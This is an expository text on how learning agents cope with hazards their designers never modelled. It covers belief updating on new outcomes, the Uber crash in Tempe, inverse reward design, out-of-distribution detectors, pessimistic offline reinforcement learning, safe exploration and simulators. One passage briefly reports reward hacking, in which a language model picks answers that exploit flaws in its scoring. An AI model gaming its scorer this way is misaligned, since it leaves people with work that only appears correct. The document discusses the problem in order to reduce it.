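Once someone discovers a new outcome, the agent has to assign it a probability. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has. Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for this step in *Reverse Bayesianism*.

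In this model, a state specifies which consequence each action would lead to, so two roads and two consequences (on time or late) give four states. If the agent then discovers that trips can end in a crash, there are three consequences and nine states. The rule moves probability from the four old states to the five new ones, reducing each old state's probability by the same percentage. Suppose the agent gave 80% to both roads being on time and 10% to only the shortcut being late. If the new states receive 10% in total, those figures become 72% and 9%, and the ratio is still eight to one.

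The rule does not determine whether the new states should receive a probability of 10%, 50% or one in a million. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. That is a reasonable defence of their theory, but the designer must still choose the probability, and which road the agent takes depends on that choice.

They also distinguish discovering a new consequence from discovering a new link to a known one. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to America. French doctors in Panama already knew of yellow fever, but they did not know that mosquitoes spread it. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes bred in the bowls. Discovering a link turns an excluded catastrophe into a possible one, and the same proportional rule applies.

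The rule's critics include Steele and Stefánsson, who argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a discovery can change how well the old possibilities explain the evidence. Suppose another vehicle stops communicating on the shortcut, and the delivery agent's only explanation is a traffic jam, so it concludes that the road is probably busy. When it learns that vehicles can crash, it has an explanation that also works on a quiet road, so a quiet road becomes more likely relative to a busy one. A defender of the rule could say that the old ratio still holds among the states without a crash, but the agent would then need another rule to find the overall odds of a quiet road.

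Whatever the right rule is, an agent can apply it only after discovering the hazard, which is too late for a single agent that learns crashes are possible by crashing.

### A hypothesis for everything else

The agent could instead prepare for discoveries by reserving some probability ε for "something not on the list", which philosophers and statisticians call a catch-all hypothesis. The statistician George Barnard argued against this in a discussion with Lindley published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Barnard denied that anyone can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Lindley was content to reserve ε for the unlisted hypotheses and reason about the listed ones as before. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the probability of every listed hypothesis depends on it.

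The catch-all also makes no definite predictions. To update on evidence $e$, the agent needs the probability of $e$ under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't supply one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, therefore represent the agent's beliefs with a set of probability assignments. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a 1% probability (ε), and then a trip takes six hours, which the listed hypotheses together gave a 1% chance. If the catch-all could have given that trip any probability from 0 to 1, the catch-all's probability is now anywhere from 0 to about 50%. This range is vague, but it indicates that the agent's list may be missing a hypothesis. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all.

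The more serious gap for decisions is that the model assigns no loss to "something else". If its probability ε is 1%, the shortcut is worth −90.1 when "something else" is a loss of 10,000, but 10.4 when it is a pleasant surprise worth 50. Karni and Vierø address this gap in a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), by adding a consequence called "none of the above" and giving it both a probability and a utility.

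Their example is a choice between two medicines. Patients have taken the old one for years without side effects, so the decision maker treats an unknown outcome from it as impossible. The new one works more often but might have effects nobody has seen. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine succeeds 70% of the time, and the new one succeeds 80% of the time and leads to something unknown 5% of the time. The new medicine is better if the unknown outcome is worth more than −2. So an agent can be more wary of one action than another without being able to describe what it is wary of. A ball of fixed radius around the agent's distribution could not achieve this.

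Karni and Vierø infer the utility a person assigns to unknown outcomes from that person's choices, and interpret it as a measure of fear or excitement. A new machine has made no choices from which to infer this utility, and its designer has no evidence about the value of an outcome that nobody can describe.

An agent has a better chance of estimating how likely a surprise is. Steele and Stefánsson start from the puzzle that agents seem to learn which situations produce surprises, even though they can't control what they are unaware of and each discovery takes them by surprise. A delivery agent could learn that new districts surprise it more often than old ones, but not from a log that records every surprise as a late arrival.

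### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed.

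The software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

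Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
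| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the software gave her a new label, it treated her as a new object with no movement history, and usually as a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned with the label. None of these predictions had her crossing into the car's path.

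The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The missing hypothesis only partly explains the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

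Uber knew that people might cross between crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect this, and some of them had seen it happen. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but more trips would not have given the software a goal that its designers had left out.

Uber's engineers changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version with this and other changes. That version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left.

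### Lava that the designer forgot

The designers in Tempe left out a way for objects to move, but designers can also leave out part of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps with dirt and grass, then sends the robot somewhere with lava, which the reward doesn't cover. A robot that takes the reward literally will cross the lava if that is the shortest route.

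Their proposal is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and to remember which maps the designer had in mind. Let $w$ be the true value of each kind of terrain, $\tilde w$ the values the designer wrote down, and $\tilde\phi$ the amount of each terrain that the robot crosses on the designer's maps when it follows $\tilde w$. The robot assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good results on their own maps, so

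$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

A larger β means a more careful designer. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. The designer's maps contain no lava, so the amount of lava is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $Z(w)$. The true value of lava therefore does not affect the fraction. If the prior treats the terrains independently, the robot learns nothing about the value of lava from reading the reward.

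Suppose a robot's reward model assigns −1 point to each square of dirt and treats every value from −10 to 10 as equally likely for a square of lava. A short route crosses five squares of dirt and three of lava, and a long route crosses 14 squares of dirt. The lava is worth zero on average, so the short route scores −5 and the long one −14, and a robot that maximises the average walks into the lava. A pessimistic robot assumes each square of lava is worth −10, so it values the short route at −5 − 30 = −35 and takes the long one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of several plausible rewards.

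This improves on a list of disasters because nobody had to tell the robot that lava is dangerous, though the robot would also avoid a harmless new kind of pavement for the same reason it avoids lava. But the calculation needs a separate count of lava squares. If the robot's camera software knows only dirt and grass and labels lava as dirt, the short route appears to be eight squares of dirt. The route then loses 8 points under every plausible reward, so pessimism about the reward doesn't steer the robot away from it. In the paper's harder tests, the robot received noisy sensor readings instead of terrain labels, but lava still produced a different pattern of readings from the other terrains. Other hazards may not be distinguishable in this way. For example, a bend with black ice may look exactly like a wet one.

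When the readings do differ, the robot can detect the difference even without a label for it. Alarms for unfamiliar inputs rely on this.

### Consequences without causes

A designer might reply that the agent doesn't need to know about lava, ice or jaywalkers. A delivery vehicle can fail in countless ways, but most of them end in one of a few conditions: it has lost power, it is damaged, or it will never earn another reward. The designer can list those conditions without listing their causes.

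This answers much of the objection to the catch-all. "Something else happens and the vehicle is destroyed" has a definite loss, −10,000, even though its cause is unspecified. The agent can also estimate its probability, because every safe trip is evidence against all causes of destruction at once. With a uniform prior over that probability, the agent takes the detour, as it did for crashes, without knowing what might happen on the shortcut. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses the same method, since its worst-case models predict that all reward stops after an unspecified event.

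But an agent that knows only the consequence has few ways to respond. It can avoid roads with short records, but it can't slow down for ice, because nothing in its model connects ice to the loss of the vehicle. It also has no reason to fear one untried road more than another, even if one has a collapsed bridge.

Warning time is also a problem. In Tempe, the software could represent an imminent collision with any object in the car's lane, and it did so 1.2 seconds before impact. To warn earlier, it had to predict that the pedestrian would enter the lane. It didn't need to label her correctly to do this, since her earlier positions showed which way she was moving, but it did need some model of how things end up in the car's path. Predicting from movement alone would cover people, dogs and runaway shopping trolleys, but not a hole in the road.

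The list of consequences can also be incomplete. Loss of power, damage and lost reward are all harms to the agent. Suppose the delivery vehicle leaks a chemical into the town's reservoir on every trip, but arrives undamaged and on time and collects its 10 points. The agent would detect the harm only if its designer had included the water supply in what it measures.

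## Detecting unfamiliar situations and treating them as dangerous

An agent can avoid a hazard it has no concept of if it has a safe action available and can detect that its situation is new. A delivery vehicle that has never encountered a flooded road can avoid driving into one without knowing what water does to an engine, as long as it detects that the road ahead is unlike anything in its records and turns round. Researchers call such a situation out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the agent's training data.

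This approach needs a detector that responds to the right kind of novelty and a default action that is safe in every situation that triggers the detector. It also assumes that new situations are dangerous and familiar ones are safe.

### Four measures of unfamiliarity

The oldest of the common measures is distance. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector measures how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

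$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features, μ is its average over the training data, and Σ records how the features vary together.

Suppose the delivery agent measures its speed and braking distance, which have a correlation of 0.9. A reading one standard deviation above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. If speed is instead one standard deviation below average, the Mahalanobis distance is 4.5, though neither measurement is unusual by itself. Ice could cause this combination of low speed and long braking distance, and the agent would detect it as unusual without knowing about ice.

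A second measure is predictive uncertainty. The detector flags a situation as unfamiliar when a network has little confidence in its best answer, or when the members of an ensemble disagree.

Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, which turn each input into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers on familiar inputs, so its error is usually larger on unfamiliar ones. Researchers invented the method in 2018 to reward agents for exploring places where the error was high, but a cautious agent treats the same error as a warning. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a similar error to penalise unusual answers from a language model. The penalty reduced reward hacking (the selection of answers that exploit flaws in the scoring) and raised accuracy on school maths problems from 71.5% to 81.1%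 when a scoring model chose among 512 answers.

The fourth measure is the error in predicted dynamics. A model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the detector compares the prediction with the actual next state. If the vehicle brakes on ice and slides, the error rises sharply. Unlike the other three, this measure can raise an alarm only after the agent has acted.

Each detector produces a score, and the designer has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Without examples of danger, designers usually set the threshold so that a small share of familiar inputs, such as 5%, exceeds it.

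### Why a detector can miss an obvious novelty

Many detectors use a network trained for another purpose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing in that training requires the network to learn what makes an unfamiliar input different. A classifier for cats and dogs needs only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an image of an airplane has the features that the network associates with dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog. The image's features are then close to those of the training data and the network's confidence is high, so neither feature distance nor uncertainty reveals that the image is new.

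Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.537, because training had never required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

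Larger networks made similar errors. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors based on confidence missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. A language network that classified whether one sentence followed from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but the detectors missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. Detectors may also flag a familiar photograph as unfamiliar when it contains several objects, because the classifier can have low confidence in each label.

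The obvious remedies help only in part. A designer can add a class for "anything else", but has to supply examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Larger networks learn more varied features, but even with the largest one tested, any detector using its features would have an error of over 5% on a hard set of images. Ensembles and similar methods can become worse at detecting novelty as familiar data accumulate, because the extra data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, and therefore about unfamiliar inputs too.

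The delivery agent has an extreme form of this problem. All 500 trips on the shortcut returned 10, so a network trained to predict the return can ignore the camera and still make no errors. A detector that used that network's features might not react even to a flood.

### Detectors for agents that act

A network that must predict the effect of each action cannot ignore as much of its input, and several detectors for reinforcement learning rely on this. PEDM (2023) trains an ensemble to predict the next state and raises an alarm when even the closest prediction is far from what happened. DEXTER (2024) instead computes 794 statistics from the recent readings of each sensor and looks for unusual combinations.

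Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the 794 statistics to two: the average of the last ten readings, and how similar the latest reading is to the others. Their detector took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. Across 24 tests in which noise disturbed the sensors or the motion of two simulated machines, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 and than DEXTER in 16. PEDM was much better at detecting some other faults, such as severe noise in the actions of a simulated arm, where it scored 0.99 and DEEDEE scored 0.65.

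These tests labelled the steps before a fault as familiar and the steps after it as unfamiliar. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) show in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that this labelling can inflate a detector's test score. A detector's output often drifts upwards during a run even if nothing goes wrong, so later steps look more unusual than earlier ones. When they split fault-free runs into "before" and "after" steps in the same way, eight of 15 detectors could still distinguish the two groups.

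Drift may also account for part of DEEDEE's score, although DEEDEE was not one of the 15. In one robot task, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for nine of ten faults, whether minor or severe. A detector that responded mainly to the fault should have scored higher on the severe ones.

Mittag and colleagues removed the effect of drift by comparing each step of a faulty run with the same step of a matching fault-free run. They tested the detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten trained agents per task. The faults were noisy sensors, sensors that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator.

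| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI (forward and backward predictions) | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Error of a single dynamics model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |

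ACTI is their own method. Some ordinary transitions are hard to predict, so a large error does not always indicate a fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore trained a second model to work backwards from the new state to the old one, hoping that ordinary difficulty would affect both models and cancel. The score starts from

$$\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t),$$

where $q_f$ is the probability density that the forward model gives to the new state and $q_r$ is the density that the backward model gives to the old one. ACTI measures how far this difference is from its usual value at that step, and averages the result over 20 steps.

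The backward model did not improve detection. A version with only the forward model, and the same calibration and averaging, did not differ significantly from ACTI in AUROC, did better on a second measure of accuracy, and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Most of the improvement they could trace came from averaging over 20 steps, which raised the AUROC by 0.040 at a medium level of fault.

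These results are much better than those for image classifiers, but the faults were abrupt and began at a fixed time. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When sensor readings arrived a few steps late, each one still looked normal, and ACTI scored only about 0.68 in the two tasks that included this fault. The delays in the table also matter, because an alarm that takes 11 steps comes too late if the hazard destroys the agent in five. The detectors achieved those delays with a threshold that nearly 5% of steps in fault-free runs exceeded, or about 50 steps in a run of 1,000.

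### Pessimism by default in offline learning

An agent can also account for unfamiliarity while it plans. This is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try actions itself. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the analyst cannot change the choices that produced the log. If the agent overestimates the value of an action missing from the log, no experience corrects the error, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions it has overestimated.

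MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, handles this by treating the unknown as a disaster:

1. It trains several models of the environment on the log.
2. It labels a combination of state and action "unknown" if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold.
3. It builds a pessimistic model in which every unknown combination leads to a halt state, with a very low reward and no way out.
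4. It plans in the pessimistic model as if that were the real world.

This method requires no examples of catastrophes. If the halt state is at least as bad as anything that could really happen, and the models are accurate wherever they agree, the agent's real return should be about as high as the pessimistic model predicts, or higher.

Suppose the delivery agent uses this method with a reward of −10,000 for halting. It has no recorded trips on the city's new bypass, so it treats the bypass as unknown and assigns it a value of −10,000. The shortcut has 500 recorded trips, all with the same result, so every model predicts a value of 10. The detour is worth 5, so the agent takes the shortcut. The models' probability of a crash is wrong by only 0.001, but the loss from a crash is so large that this error reverses the ranking of the shortcut and the detour.

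Conservative Q-learning, also from 2020, applies a penalty without building a model of the environment. During training, it lowers the learned values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions in the log. An unrecorded action therefore has to look much better than a recorded one before the agent will choose it.

A uniform penalty also suppresses actions that are unfamiliar but good. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to separate good unfamiliar actions from bad ones. Their method adds noise to an action and has a network restore the original. A large error indicates that the action is unfamiliar. A dynamics model then predicts the state that the unfamiliar action would lead to. If that state is familiar, and worth at least as much as the state that the best recorded action leads to, the action gets a bonus. Otherwise, training pushes the action's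 value towards the lowest possible return. Wang and colleagues report that their method matches or beats earlier ones on standard benchmarks, especially when the log contains mediocre behaviour.

This method might let the delivery agent use the bypass, because the trip ends at a familiar address. But the dynamics model has no data about the bypass either. If the bypass had a collapsed bridge, a model trained on other roads would probably still predict a safe arrival.

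### When to act and when to abstain

Offline methods never have to decide whether to try something new in order to learn about it. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that does, and that can lose any amount in a single attempt. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and their model has these parts:

- The agent meets $T$ situations, one at a time. Each is a point $x$ in a space of $n$ dimensions, drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know.
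- It either abstains, for a reward of 0 and no information, or commits to its existing policy, for a reward of $r(x)$ plus random noise that averages zero.
- $r(x)$ is never above 1, but it has no lower limit.
- The origin represents the most familiar situation, and $r(0)$ is positive. The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is.
- $r$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance (the smoothness assumption that step-by-step exploration also makes).

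They measure success by regret, the total shortfall against an agent that knows $r$ and always makes the better choice. An agent has learned successfully if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per situation shrinks to zero.

Their first theorem shows why the agent needs caution. Suppose the probability that a situation lies at distance $d$ or more is $1/d$ for every $d \ge 1$, and that $r(x) = 1 - L\lVert x\rVert$. An agent that always commits in the first situation loses about $L$ times the distance. The probability of a distance between 1 and 2 is 1/2, between 2 and 4 is 1/4, and between 4 and 8 is 1/8. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but its losses are about twice as large, so every band adds at least $L/2$ to the expected loss. There are infinitely many bands, so the expected regret is infinite.

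The same argument works for any distribution with an infinite average distance, and for an agent that commits with some fixed probability or after a fixed number of rounds. Many standard algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action once. An infinite average distance is an extreme assumption, because real sensors have limited ranges. With a finite average, the expected loss from a blind first attempt is finite but can still be very large.

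The second theorem shows that caution is not always enough. Its proof returns to the earlier example in which every situation lies at distance $T$ and committing always pays either 1 or $1-LT$. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent ever commits, which is the same in both cases because abstaining teaches it nothing. In the bad case, its expected regret is at least $q(LT-1)$. In the good case, it is at least $(1-q)T$. The average of the two is

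$$\tfrac12\big[q(LT-1)+(1-q)T\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\min(LT-1,\;T),$$

so in at least one case the regret grows in proportion to $T$, whatever $q$ is. If everything is far from the familiar, no strategy can learn safely.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that works for any fixed distribution of situations:

1. Draw a ball around the origin with radius $\ln T$, and always abstain outside it.
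2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
3. For each cube, keep the average reward from committing there, with a margin for error that shrinks as attempts accumulate.
4. Commit in a cube unless its average plus the margin is below zero. After that, abstain there permanently.

Inside the ball, the agent commits in every cube that it has not yet shown to be harmful. The size of the ball limits how much it can lose by doing so. By the smoothness assumption, the average reward at any point inside cannot be much worse than $-L\ln T$, which is about −14 when $T$ is a million and $L$ is 1. The agent can withstand many losses of that size while it learns.

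The expected regret is at most of the order of

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\,\Pr\big(\lVert x\rVert\ge \ln T\big),$$

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball. The second is the cost of abstaining outside it, where the agent misses at most one point per situation. For a fixed distribution, the share of situations outside the ball shrinks as the radius grows, so both terms grow more slowly than $T$.

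The number of cubes is a serious problem when situations have many dimensions. The table gives approximate figures for a million situations.

| Dimensions $n$ | Side of each cube | Cubes in the ball | Regret grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2,800 | $T^{2/3}$ |
| 2 | 0.03 | 600,000 | $T^{3/4}$ |
| 3 | 0.06 | 44 million | $T^{4/5}$ |
| 8 | 0.25 | 340 trillion | $T^{9/10}$ |

With three dimensions, the cubes already outnumber the situations 44 to 1. If the situations were spread evenly over the ball, the agent would rarely return to the same cube, so it would learn almost nothing about which ones to avoid. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Liaw and Plaut suggest letting each attempt inform neighbouring cubes, which would help, but they do not expect this to remove the dependence on dimension entirely.

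The algorithm also needs to know $L$, the noise level and $T$ in advance. No single loss in this model is permanent, because an agent that faces enough further situations could always make up for it. Liaw and Plaut suggest that traps with no escape would be a better model of some catastrophes.

The assumption that committing is worthwhile in the most familiar situation also fails for the shortcut, whose true average return is slightly below zero. A designer who judged by the 500 trips would not notice this.

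### New but harmless

Most new situations are harmless. The delivery vehicle may encounter a repainted bridge, an unfamiliar brand of lorry or the first snow of the year and still arrive on time. If it treats each of these as a threat, the precautions hinder its work without preventing any harm.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmless unfamiliar situations from those that lead to failure. Their robots learned from demonstrations how to do five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The tests included changes to the blocks, the rope and the chair's starting position, and the robots handled some of these changes.

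Their system, FIPER, combines two signals to predict when a robot will fail. The first uses random network distillation to measure whether the recent observations are unfamiliar. The second measures whether the robot's possible next actions, which it generates in a batch before each movement, are scattered. If the actions cluster around one or a few clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, the robot has a definite plan, but if they are scattered, it probably does not. FIPER predicts a failure only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are scattered.

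FIPER needs no examples of failure for training. Römer and colleagues set its thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal, most sensitive threshold | 100% | 5% |
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% |
| Both signals, intermediate threshold | 72% | 84% |
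| Both signals, strictest threshold | 59% | 87% |

The average of the two percentages was 78% with both signals and the most sensitive threshold, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. On average, the alarm came 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task. But it interrupted about a third of the successful runs, and with less sensitive thresholds it missed many more failures.

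For the two stricter thresholds, Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in successful runs of the familiar kind. They prove no limit on missed failures, because that would require data about failures. They chose the threshold type and averaging-window length based on how well each performed in the tests, which included failures. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison is fair, but results on a new task could be worse.

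The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the delivery agent meets an unfamiliar hazard that would cause a crash. Its detector catches 95% of these trips and raises a false alarm on 12.8% of the others (ACTI's rates, although those were for single steps). Over 100,000 trips, it prevents 95 crashes and raises about 12,800 false alarms. If the agent responds by taking the detour, it loses 5 points per false alarm, or about 64,000 in total. The prevented crashes save about 950,000 points, so the detector is worth using unless each response loses more than about 74 points.

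Frequent false alarms can also weaken the response to real ones. Mittag and colleagues warn that operators may learn to ignore alerts. Concern about false alarms was also the reason for the one-second braking delay in Tempe.

### Familiar but dangerous

After 500 trips, the shortcut is familiar, so none of the four measures would give a warning there, and neither would a better detector of unfamiliar situations. Even the dynamics model makes no unusual errors until the crash begins.

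An agent that avoids only what is new would therefore refuse the safe bypass and take the shortcut, which would look more familiar after every safe trip. An alarm with a single threshold may also treat the shortcut and the much better-known detour as equally familiar, while the rule of three distinguishes them.

Novelty detection is more useful when danger comes from a change in conditions, such as a flood or a failing sensor. It cannot replace an estimate of how often things go wrong under normal conditions.

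### When stopping is unsafe

The default action also has to be safe. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining gives a payoff of exactly zero in every situation, however unfamiliar. This is reasonable for a program that recommends trades, because it can decline to recommend one. A vehicle on a motorway, a surgical robot in the middle of an operation or an aircraft in flight has no such option.

Suppose the delivery agent responds to an alarm by stopping in the road, and each stop carries a 1% chance that another vehicle hits and destroys it. At the same alarm rates, it would stop about 12,900 times in 100,000 trips. Those stops would cause about 129 crashes while preventing 95.

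A designer can choose a better default, such as slowing down, pulling over at the next safe place or handing control to a person. But the evidence that the default is safe also comes from familiar situations. The vehicle may have stopped safely thousands of times at the side of a street but never in a tunnel full of smoke. In the tunnel, predicting the result of stopping is as much an extrapolation as predicting the result of driving on.

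## Whether simulators can supply the missing experience

An agent could use a simulator, a program that calculates how a situation would develop, to find out what happens if it stops in a smoke-filled tunnel. On the real shortcut, 3,000 trips would probably reveal the hazard, but they would also destroy about three vehicles. In a simulator, the agent could make those trips overnight and start again after every crash. A simulator therefore seems to let an agent learn about dangers that it avoids in reality.

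A simulated trip ends in a crash only if something in the simulator causes one. The developers may have programmed the hazard and set how often it occurs, or it may arise from the simulated physics or from a combination of parts that they never considered. If the simulator lacks the mechanism behind a hazard, the agent will never encounter that hazard there, however long it trains.

### Making a known hazard frequent

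A simulator that reproduces the shortcut's true crash rate spends 999 of every 1,000 trips on ordinary journeys. Importance sampling makes crashes frequent and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of outcome $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator, then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[R] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,R(x)\right].$$

The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the outcome's importance weight. The formula requires $q$ to be positive for every outcome that is possible under $p$.

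Suppose half the simulated trips on the shortcut end in a crash. A crash then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and an ordinary trip has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 250 of 500 simulated trips end in a crash, the estimated average return is

$$\frac{250 \times 0.002 \times (-10{,}000) + 250 \times 1.998 \times 10}{500} = -0.01,$$

which is the true value. With 260 crashes, the estimate would be −0.8. The typical error is about 0.9 points, compared with 14 for 500 trips simulated at the true rate. Without importance sampling, the agent would need about 125,000 simulated trips to do as well.

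But the designer has to supply the figure of 1 in 1,000. The table uses the same 500 simulated trips with other values of $p$.

| Crash probability the designer supplies | Weight of a crash | Average return | CVaR at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | −0.01 | −991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 9.0 | −90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 9.99 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The detour is worth 5, so in the last two rows even the risk-averse agent takes the shortcut, despite having crashed 250 times in training. Importance sampling reduces the error from too few trips, but it can't correct a wrong value of $p$.

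### Training on the hardest conditions

Greenberg and colleagues built importance sampling into CeSoR, an algorithm for training risk-averse agents. The designer chooses conditions that the simulator can vary, such as the behaviour of another driver, and gives their usual probabilities. CeSoR then identifies the conditions that lead to the worst returns and samples them more often. It weights each condition by its usual probability divided by its current one. A fifth of the episodes still follow the usual probabilities, in case other conditions become dangerous as the agent's policy changes.

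In one test, a simulated car had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without colliding. The driver chose a new action every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so only about 4% of episodes included hard braking. CeSoR sampled turns and hard braking more often. Its agent learned to keep a safer distance and avoided the rare accidents that a risk-neutral agent had. In the worst 1% of episodes, its average penalty was 28% lower than that of agents trained by standard methods.

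Greenberg and colleagues also found that training only on the worst episodes can hide successful strategies, a problem they call "blindness to success". In their maze with the guard, an agent that optimises CVaR at the 5% level should take a long path that avoids the guard. A standard risk-averse agent took this path in up to half of its training episodes, but it learned only from the worst 5% of episodes, which never included the long path. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of these worst episodes, and they all had the same return of −32. With no differences in return to learn from, the algorithm stopped changing the policy.

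CeSoR therefore trains the agent on all the episodes at first, and narrows the training to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. This schedule alone made the agent less risk-averse, and it learned the short path. Sampling the guard more often, without the schedule, kept the agent from learning the long path. Only the combination worked, which suggests that an agent needs experience of both the danger and how to avoid it.

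CeSoR can make hard braking more frequent, but it cannot add an action that the designer left out. Greenberg and colleagues change the probabilities of the conditions while keeping the set of conditions that can occur fixed. They also limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. In the two-road example, this limit would raise a crash's weight from 0.002 to 0.2, so each crash would count a hundred times as much as it should.

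### Hazards that nobody wrote in

A simulator can also produce crashes that nobody programmed. If it models temperature, water and tyre friction, water from a leaking gutter might freeze overnight on a bend and make the vehicle skid. Twenty conditions that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations, far more than a designer could write out.

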